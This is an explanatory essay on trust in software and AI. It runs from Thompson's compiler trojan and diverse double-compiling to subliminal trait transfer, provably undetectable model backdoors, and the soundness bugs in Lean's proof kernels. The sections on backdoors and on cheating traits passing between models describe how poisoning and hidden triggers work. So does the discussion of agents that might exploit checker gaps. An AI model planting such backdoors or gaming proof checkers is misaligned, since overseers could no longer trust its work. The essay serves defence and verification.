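Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how a compiler can hide a change from everyone who reads its source. The paper is the text of his 1983 Turing Award lecture. He built up to the hidden change in three stages.

Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can store part of its text once and use it twice, which avoids the endless nesting that would result if it had to quote itself in full. This English instruction works the same way: Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction again. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

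In the second stage, a compiler retains information that has been removed from its source code. The C compiler is written in C. Suppose programmers want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. The old compiler rejects any source that uses \v, so they first write the character's numerical code, 11, and compile that. They install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The source no longer contains 11, but every later compiler gets the number from the binary that compiled it.

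For the third stage, Thompson altered the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and add code to it that accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations, using the copying technique from the first stage. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both alterations from the source. From then on, whenever the corrupt binary compiled the clean source, it produced another corrupt compiler.

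Thompson's demonstration shows that reading source code cannot establish what a program does if untrusted tools turn that source into the running program. Other kinds of evidence might still establish it. Thompson himself concluded more broadly that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody could follow that advice, since it would also mean creating the compiler and the processor. He added that he could have tampered with another tool, or even the processor's microcode, and that such changes become harder to detect at lower levels.

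Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), a study of weaknesses in the Multics operating system. They observed that an intruder could alter the system's compiler to insert a trap door whenever it compiled the most privileged part of Multics. Because the compiler was written in the language it compiled, the alteration could survive even if the compiler was recompiled. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as simpler attacks, which they priced at under $4,000, and that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times more a trivial sum. Thompson explained the mechanism and made it work.

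### Diverse double-compiling

Recompiling everything from clean source doesn't help, because the company does so with the corrupt compiler. Many compiler developers have their compiler compile itself, use the result to compile the source again, and check that the two results agree. A corrupt compiler can also pass this test by reproducing itself faithfully.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a defence that does work, from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It uses a second compiler, T, of different origin. Let A be the binary the company suspects and S its published source. In the simplest case, A's makers say they produced it by compiling S with a compiler they had also built from S.

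| Step | Compiler that runs | Source it compiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | S | Should be identical to A |
| First compilation | T | S | A new compiler, B |
| Second compilation | B | S | Another new compiler, C |
| Comparison | None | None | C should be identical to A, bit for bit |

B will not look like A, because T translates source into different machine instructions, but this does not matter. Wheeler explains why with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two sound compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, and both binaries will print 4. A and B are likewise supposed to be translations of one program, S, so when both receive S as input, they should produce the same output, which for a compiler is a binary.

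If A contains Thompson's alterations, it still passes the preliminary check. But T presumably does not put them into B, so B does not put them into C, and the comparison reveals a difference. If A's makers built it with an older version of the compiler, the first compilation uses that version's source instead.

Wheeler proved that a match establishes that A corresponds to S, under three main assumptions:

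1. T translates S correctly.
2. S describes a compiler that can itself translate S correctly.
3. The computers and the comparison program do not falsify the result, and the company compares the real files.

By the first assumption, B does what S specifies. By the second, B therefore translates S correctly, so C also does what S specifies, as does A if it is identical to C. Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to find a formal version of this proof and a separate program to check it, but a proof checker is also a program produced by a compiler.

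Wheeler also proved that a match will occur if A's makers built it honestly and the compiler is deterministic. Random numbers, memory addresses and the time of day can all affect a compiler's output, so engineers have to remove them or hold them constant first. A mismatch shows that some assumption is false, but not necessarily that there was an attack. In his trial on tcc, a small C compiler, one cause was an ordinary defect in handling 8-bit values. He also applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and to a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

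T only has to translate S correctly. It can otherwise be slow, lack features, mistranslate other programs, or even contain hidden code of its own. If A is corrupt, it escapes detection only if T mistranslates S in exactly the way that makes A's hidden code reappear in C. Any other mistake that affects C would make it differ from A and raise an alarm. The attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, perhaps without knowing which second compiler the company will choose, and the company can repeat the test with a third.

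The company could instead use T for everything, but then it would depend on T alone. With Wheeler's comparison, an attacker must subvert two compilers, and the company trusts T for only one property on one input.

A perfect match doesn't show whether S is harmless. Somebody still has to read it, and Wheeler warns that an attacker can write malicious source that looks innocent. But the method makes reading the source useful again, after Thompson's attack had made it useless.

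### Reproducible builds and a 357-byte seed

Attackers often don't need to corrupt a compiler, because they can replace the finished binary. A genuine signature doesn't show that a binary came from reviewed code, and LiteLLM's malicious October release had one. Reproducible builds can show this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary. The bookkeeping company could ask two outside firms to rebuild its broker from the reviewed source and compare hashes. If an attacker who controlled only the company's build system altered the binary, its hash would differ from the other two.

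Reproducible builds are practical on a large scale. Debian, a major distribution of the Linux operating system, has reproduced more than nine in ten of its packages in its tests. But Wheeler observes, in a note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, that reproducible builds counter tampering with a binary but not a subverted compiler. If all three firms use the same corrupt compiler, they will all get the same corrupt broker. The method also doesn't help if the attacker has changed the source package. In 2024, an engineer discovered malicious code hidden in the released source packages of XZ Utils, a compression tool, and an honest rebuild from those packages could have reproduced it.

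Bootstrappable builds reduce the need to trust a compiler's predecessors by rebuilding the compiler from a tiny program. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a system for installing software, announced that they could build its packages from a 357-byte seed program. Guix had earlier started from about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries. The seed only converts hexadecimal digits, which a person can type, into the bytes they stand for. Engineers use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then an assembler, a simple C compiler, and eventually modern versions of GCC.

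The 357 bytes come to 714 hexadecimal digits, so a patient person with the processor's manual could check every instruction. That check doesn't cover the existing operating system kernel that runs the early steps, the ready-made program that coordinates them, or the processor that executes them all. Somebody also needs to read the source code of each tool in the chain, and the later tools are large. Still, this process leaves much less to take on trust than before, and a compiler built this way makes a good second compiler for Wheeler's test.

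### Hidden inheritance between models

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an older one, the teacher. They filter the data first, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

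1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask this student about its favourite animal.

In one test by Nief and colleagues, a model with seven billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The figure was at most about 20% when they gave the trained model different standing instructions from those used in training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

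Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise in much smaller models, where the effect persisted when they adjusted all the weights. They also varied how closely teacher and student were related. They compared each student with control students whose training numbers came from a teacher without the preference, and counted the student as affected if it was more likely than every control to name the animal.

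| Relation between teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows concern Pythia models. Even the lowest counts were well above chance, so unrelated models can pass on a trait, though usually far more weakly than related ones. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred just as often, the Pythia students still acquired between 40% and 92% of the effect, so part of the signal was just a preference for certain numbers. In the OLMo models, number frequencies accounted for only 5% to 36% of the effect.

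Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that traits more complicated than a harmless liking for wolves can pass between copies of one model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat in a chess game that a player could win only by cheating. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency.

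The French rule resembles Thompson's number 11. Nobody could find the rule by reading the student's training data, because it came from the model that produced the data. But Thompson's compiler copied its alterations perfectly, while the student models in Dubiński and colleagues' work always fell short of their teachers. Over several generations, a trait would probably fade unless training reinforced it.

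Traits can also pass through ratings. In Kim and Choi's (2026) *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student model wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored them. The student saw only the scores, but in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups its preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small and typically didn't change the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no shifts with judges from another model family.

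Better filtering may not be enough to stop a deliberate attack of this kind. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned training data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a hidden trait by examining the finished model can be impossible in practice. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it make slight changes to any application so that the model approves it.

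Their first theorem covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers. The firm can add a backdoor to any such model, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. The second covers a bank that has all the weights and the training data. For certain simple kinds of network, no efficient method can distinguish the model with the backdoor from an honest one. Both theorems depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, so anyone who could reliably detect the backdoor could also solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

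In the second construction, the firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result to a class of deeper networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. Even with unlimited computing power, no one could reliably tell a backdoored network of this kind from a clean one. The theorems about inspecting weights don't cover large language models as developers ordinarily train them, but they rule out a general test for backdoors that works on every network.

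Backdoors are harder to hide when the attacker has less control over training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. Such an attack works only if the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could then learn the rule by running the same training. But defenders seldom have inputs labelled to show which are triggers, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem.

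It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, credit this comparison to Or Zamir, and illustrate the method with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and someone wants 30 + 45. Instead of asking directly, they pick a random number, say 62, and use the program three times:

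- 30 + 62 = 92
- 45 − 62 = −17, which is 83 modulo 100
- 92 + 83 = 175, which is 75 modulo 100

The random number cancels out, leaving the right answer. Corrupting the program's answer to 30 + 45 hardly matters, because the program almost never receives that question. Any of the three steps may still go wrong by chance, but repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

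Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for models whose task has a suitable mathematical structure, for example when the true answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial. The method has to turn one question into other, random-looking questions whose answers determine the answer to the first. Nobody knows how to do that for "Is this deployment safe?", so the method currently can't protect the bookkeeping company's AI monitor.

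### What could take the place of the second compiler

Wheeler's method relies on a compiler's source specifying what the compiler should do, so that two correct translations of it must behave alike. Training data and training code don't specify a model's behaviour in this way. Two untampered training runs that start from different random numbers produce models that answer some questions differently, and neither model is wrong. The method also relies on comparing two files bit by bit, but separately trained models never match, and comparing their answers covers only the questions someone thought to ask.

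**Retraining** is the nearest equivalent of a reproducible build. An auditor repeats the training with the same data, code and random numbers, then compares the resulting weights. Exact agreement is hard because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and different chips may add in different orders. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat.

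A full repeat also costs about as much as the original training. An auditor could save money by having the developer store the weights at 1,000 points during training, then repeating only 50 randomly chosen stretches between them. The auditor would almost certainly repeat at least one tampered stretch if there were 100, but would have only a 5% chance if there were one. To plant the backdoor that depends on random numbers, the developer needs to tamper only where training uses those numbers. That may be at the very start, so the auditor should always check the start.

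Even then, repeating the training with the developer's own random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say the customer must supply the random numbers, have proof that the developer drew them properly, or have several parties generate them together. With that precaution, retraining can show that a model came from the stated recipe, but not that the recipe was sound, because a second student trained on numbers from the same teacher may also pick up the teacher's preference for wolves.

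**Independent data lineages** address the recipe, which brings them closer to Wheeler's second compiler. The developer trains one student on data from its usual teacher and another on data from an unrelated model, then compares their behavior. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that using an unrelated teacher greatly weakens hidden inheritance but does not eliminate it. They also cite work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, which can carry more than lists of numbers. Few lineages are fully separate, since much of the text on the web now comes from a handful of popular models.

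The larger difficulty is comparing the results. If Wheeler's two binaries differ, engineers know that something needs explaining, even if they don't know what to look for. But two students with different teachers will differ in thousands of innocent ways, so a difference alone is not a warning sign. The developer can test both for a trait it already suspects, such as cheating at games, but would probably miss a trait with an unknown trigger.

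**Provenance records** list which model produced each batch of data, along with hashes of the data, the code and the weights. They don't detect faults themselves, but once someone finds a fault in a teacher, the developer can use them to trace which later models trained on its output. Auditors can also use the records to decide what to examine, such as the documents used to train a teacher. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about the same measured preference could pass it on to very different degrees, depending on the documents that had instilled it. Anyone who can alter the records can hide a connection, so they need the same protection as the company's log.

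None of these methods gives the assurance about a model that Wheeler's method gives about a compiler. Software written by a model is easier to check than the model itself. AI models now write much of the code at the leading AI companies, possibly including the sandboxes, brokers and monitoring tools that contain later models. A model with a hidden trait could write a subtly faulty broker, but the broker would still be ordinary source code. If it is short enough and they take the time, engineers can read it, test it, rebuild it independently and check the compiler. If the bookkeeping company wants a model's help in controlling deployments, having the model write a small program that enforces the rules can give more assurance than asking it to judge each deployment.

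## Small checkers for large results: machine-checked proofs

Engineers who read a broker written by a model can still misread it. For some results, a program can do most of the reading for them. Suppose a client sends the bookkeeping company one payment of £18,417.60 without saying which of 40 unpaid invoices it covers, and the agent answers that it covers seven of them. There are about a trillion ways to choose from 40 invoices (2^40), so finding a set with the right total takes a clever program or a great many guesses. To check the answer, the company only has to look up seven amounts and add them. It doesn't need to know how the agent found them.

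The agent's list is a *certificate*, meaning information that comes with a result and lets a small program confirm it. The *specification* is the statement of what the program has to confirm, here that the listed invoices are unpaid and add up to the payment. An agent could satisfy this specification by listing one invoice twice. Requiring the invoices to be different prevents that, but the answer may still be wrong. The client had only one set of invoices in mind, but if the 40 invoices come to £40,000, the trillion possible sets share only about four million possible totals, so each total matches about 275,000 sets on average.

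Machine-checked proof is the most favourable way to stop the regress of checks, because the company no longer has to trust the agent, which is the least trustworthy party. If the agent is careless or hostile, its false totals fail the addition check. The company still has to trust the checking program, which is short, and the specification.

### Proofs as certificates

In mathematics the certificate is a formal proof, which breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check each one against the rules of logic. People write these proofs with a program called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and its users have since built a shared library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems.

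A Lean user, or an AI model, writes fairly short instructions, which Lean's front end expands into a complete proof. The *proof kernel*, a small program inside the proof assistant, checks the complete proof and is the only part that can accept it. Even many bugs in the front end don't put any theorem in doubt, as long as the kernel rejects every invalid proof.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the kernel follows only the steps in the finished proof. If a mathematician has ten plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 routes to explore, but the kernel checks only 20 steps. Real proofs are far longer, yet the kernel stays the same size. This became important when AI models began to write formal proofs in bulk. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and fills about 500,000 lines.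 Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, which its AI produced in 11 days.

Nobody will read 13 million lines, so people who accept the theorem must trust other things. *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics* (Paulson, 2023) lists the checking program, its axioms, the hardware and, realistically, the encoding of the statement. In 2026, both the checking program and the encoding had problems.

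### Two missing checks

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language, Rust.

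The disproof was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the official kernel had omitted a check on one kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. A kernel that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after the report.

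Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel omitted, but it omitted a different, unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had already reported that gap, and the current version of nanoda no longer had it. The disproof therefore needed two separate mistakes and an outdated copy of nanoda to pass both checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, the two checkers gave less protection than two unrelated mistakes would suggest, because anyone who knows of a gap in each can look for a proof that exploits both.

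A wider search for bugs followed, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped by running an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity on the official kernel. The system found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught and the developers fixed.

Some users suggested restricting Lean's front end so that nobody could write such a proof. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can skip the front end and write the proof files directly. His reasoning matches the old requirements for a reference monitor. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, no matter who sends it or how.

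People also began to worry that an AI agent might look for a gap in the kernel when the honest proof was too hard. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that agents will learn to defeat formal checks if they have to pass them in training, and announces a one-year bet on it. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, reports that he has never seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone had asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look as if one had. He is well placed to know, but he would not have seen an agent that succeeded quietly.

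### A checker with its own proof

By then Breitner had started on a more thorough remedy. On 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, modelled on set theory. The checker could have had mistakes, but every proof it accepted would have come with a separate justification. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, so he gave it up. He turned instead to a checker with a single proof that it never accepts anything false.

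That checker is con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its proof of consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. On 15 October, de Moura announced that Lean now came with four kernels besides the official one (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and that a single command would run a project through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is an interpretation under which all the accepted definitions and theorems are true at once. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept one.

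The proof covers con-leche's source code, but Lean's compiler or its library for very large numbers might still introduce a mistake. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust kernel, con-ron, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking method. A compiler bug could make both kernels accept an invalid proof only if Lean's tools and Rust's tools happened to fail in matching ways. Wheeler's second compiler gives the same kind of protection against Thompson's trick.

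| What a user relies on | What supports it | What the support depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem that con-leche accepts | con-leche's check of the proof | con-leche's method, and the program that actually runs |
| con-leche's method | A formal proof that it accepts no contradiction | The official kernel, which checked this proof; the consistency of set theory |
| The con-leche program that runs | Lean's compiler, and agreement with con-ron | No matching bug in the tools for Lean and for Rust |
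| con-ron's method | A formal proof that it follows con-leche's | Aeneas; the kernel that checked this proof; everything that con-leche's method depends on |

Users run con-leche partly to catch the official kernel's mistakes, but they still rely on that kernel to have checked con-leche's own proof correctly. Before, they relied on it for every proof that anyone might submit, including proofs designed to get errors past it. Now they need it to be right about just one. This reliance would be circular if each checker's approval were the only reason to trust the other. But con-leche's proof is public and the same for every user, and because it is an ordinary Lean proof, a doubter can also check it with nanoda.

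Suppose the official kernel has an undiscovered gap, and someone submits a false theorem that slips through it. Con-leche will also accept the theorem only if its own method is faulty, which would mean that its consistency proof is wrong and that the official kernel accepted that proof too. So a single programming mistake in either kernel is not enough to make both accept a false theorem. The arrangement could still fail in two ways. First, set theory might be inconsistent, which would make con-leche's proof worthless. By Gödel's theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and mathematicians accept set theory largely because a century of hard use has turned up no contradiction. Second, Claude might have used a gap in the official kernel when writing the consistency proof, whether by accident or not. Running nanoda on that proof is a good test for this, since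 nanoda has a different author and a different history of mistakes.

Lean's checkers vary considerably in this kind of independence. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean takes part of its design from the official kernel, and it had the same gap in July. His project to prove lean4lean correct had not yet covered the faulty part, but de Moura expects that it would have exposed the gap once it did.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, deny that any of this stops the regress. Citing Thompson, they argue that to accept a machine-checked proof, a mathematician must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They are right about the compiler and the kernel but wrong about the model, because a valid proof remains valid whatever reasoning produced it, just as the seven invoices add up however the agent found them. They also attribute nanoda's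 failure in July to blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but de Moura describes two unrelated omissions.

Their warning about shared libraries is more convincing. If one false theorem entered Mathlib, people could build any number of others on it. The best answer is that rechecking has become fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, so after someone finds a gap in a kernel, the developers can repair it and retest the entire library the same day.

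### Are independent checkers dead weight?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from what happened in July. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he criticizes the stored proof itself. He cites a March 2026 post on de Moura's site for the view that a stored proof is a certificate others can check independently, but he thinks nobody needs such a certificate.

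Paulson's alternative goes back half a century to Robin Milner. In Milner's design, the programming language treats "theorem" as a protected kind of data, which only the kernel's rules of inference can create. Other parts of the program can combine theorems freely but cannot forge one. Once a theorem exists, the program can discard the steps that led to it, which saves a great deal of memory. Paulson compares keeping the steps for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In July, the kernel and the second checker both failed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

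De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, described several such cases, in which nanoda caught mistakes that Selsam's search turned up. These cases answer the claim that second checkers catch nothing, but they are weaker evidence that second checkers are worth using in ordinary work, because people hunting for bugs produced them on purpose and no mathematician was about to publish a false theorem.

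A stored proof also has an advantage that Paulson's comparison leaves out. Once exported, it is only data, so a recipient can check it without running any of the author's code. Under Milner's design, a recipient confirms a theorem by rerunning the author's program, which is harmless when the author is a colleague but may not be when the author is an AI. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how its writer sandboxed Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem before compiling them, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine.

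Paulson also recommends putting less in the kernel, and the events of 2026 support him. The gap in July was in the kernel's built-in support for an elaborate kind of definition. Isabelle, HOL Light and similar systems construct such definitions from a few simple axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson admits that this work is tedious, "like breaking rocks", but it needs doing only once. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify their kernel's logic, and Arthur Adjedj is writing simpler kernels for Lean.

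### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from an easily understood set of exceptions.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the same day. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had at first declined the proof because it contained a kind of definition they didn't yet support, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Declining a proof is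 different from rejecting it, and is what a checker should do with material it can't interpret, because a checker that let such material through would have a gap like the ones in July.

By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result and listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted it.

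None of these people had to read the 17 million lines, but they had to know what the lines proved. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It is short: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Community members put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. To check the statement, a reader needs to understand that one sentence and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

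### What exactly has been proved

The community followed a test that the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, had published nine days earlier. It consists of four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other?
4. Is the proof valid?

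Software can deal with the last three. Checking the match with ordinary language takes somebody who understands both versions. The Xena Project gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily this goes wrong. It states that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

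A mistake of that sort usually gets noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from the version of Goldbach's conjecture in which every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. The formal statement required p + q − n to be zero, which in ordinary arithmetic means that p + q = n. But Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet the condition for every n, and the proof is trivial. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted it, because the statement is true as written. But 3 + 3 equals n for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that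 Karazoupis tried.

An expert would spot that subtraction quickly in a short file, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups among them, and considers Axiom's success in proving the theorem the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That success is good evidence against mistakes that would have made the statement false, but it does little to exclude mistakes that weakened it.

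Sometimes the code was never meant to cover the paper's main result. Of the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, the Xena Project counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who sees only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture was machine-checked.

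Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine another mismatch, between a formal proof and the written argument that accompanies it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem was true and Lean had checked the new proof, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

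Bastounis and colleagues found milder discrepancies in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the written paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean code needs m + 5. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check on the written proof. Similarly, if a coding agent delivers a program, a formal proof about it and a written explanation, the proof supports the program, but the approver still can't rely on the explanation.

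Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can check whether the two versions match for every possible text. For instance, a text may define a number as the smallest one with some property, and there may be no general method for deciding whether such a number exists. This rules out a perfect translator, but a careful person or a good program can still get a particular statement right. Current practice is a more immediate concern. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, examined one book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as done, and could not find a single one without a fatal error.

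Even a statement that everyone reads correctly may fail to capture what people wanted to know. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that they allow infinitely fast flow at some point. The official wording, from 2000, allows a solution in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a highly contrived force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the mathematician Luis Silvestre thinks this settles the prize question but leaves the most important one open. Three other mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method can never work without the force. The theorem still holds, and the dispute is over the specification, which an eminent expert wrote with care and the whole field had 26 years to read.

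### Certificates for an agent's conduct

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The bookkeeping company could ask its agent for something similar. The main obstacle was once the effort of writing such proofs, but that has fallen sharply now that AI can produce millions of lines of them. Whether a proof would help depends on what the company wants to know.

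| Question | Possible certificate | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| When the new code splits a bill, do the parts always add up to the whole? | A formal proof about the code | Whether customers want bills split that way |
| Does this payment match these invoices? | The list of invoices | Whether the client meant to pay those |
| Did the agent open a forbidden file? | If it did, one entry in the log | If no entry exists, whether the log is complete |
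| Did version 212 pass its tests? | A signed test report | Whether the signer was honest and the tests were any good |
| Did the agent do what the user wanted? | None | The whole question |
| Is the agent pursuing a goal of its own? | None | The whole question |

Formal proofs work for the bill because the company can specify exactly what it wants and the checker has access to the entire program. The log and the test report concern events, and logic alone can't establish that an event happened. For those, the company needs a record that the agent can't influence, such as one kept by a logging program on a separate machine. A single entry can often show misconduct, but the record can show good conduct only if it is complete.

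Proofs about the user's wishes or the agent's goals fail at an earlier stage, because nobody has a specification of either that a program could check. A program can check a substitute, such as "the agent changed only files that the request mentioned". That rule is useful, but an agent could satisfy it while putting a harmful change in one of those files.

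## When a second layer adds assurance

No program can check whether the agent did what the user wanted, so the bookkeeping company depends on the AI monitor and the human approver. Both sometimes miss things, and the company could add more checks. The value of another check depends mainly on whether it misses the same cases as the existing ones.

### The arithmetic of layers

A safeguard that needs all of its parts to work becomes less reliable as parts are added. Suppose the approver's refusal takes effect only if five parts work: the screen that displays the change, the approval service, the database of approvals, the broker, and the clock that decides when a ticket has expired. If each part works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five work 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of the time. A sixth such part would lower this to about 94.1%.

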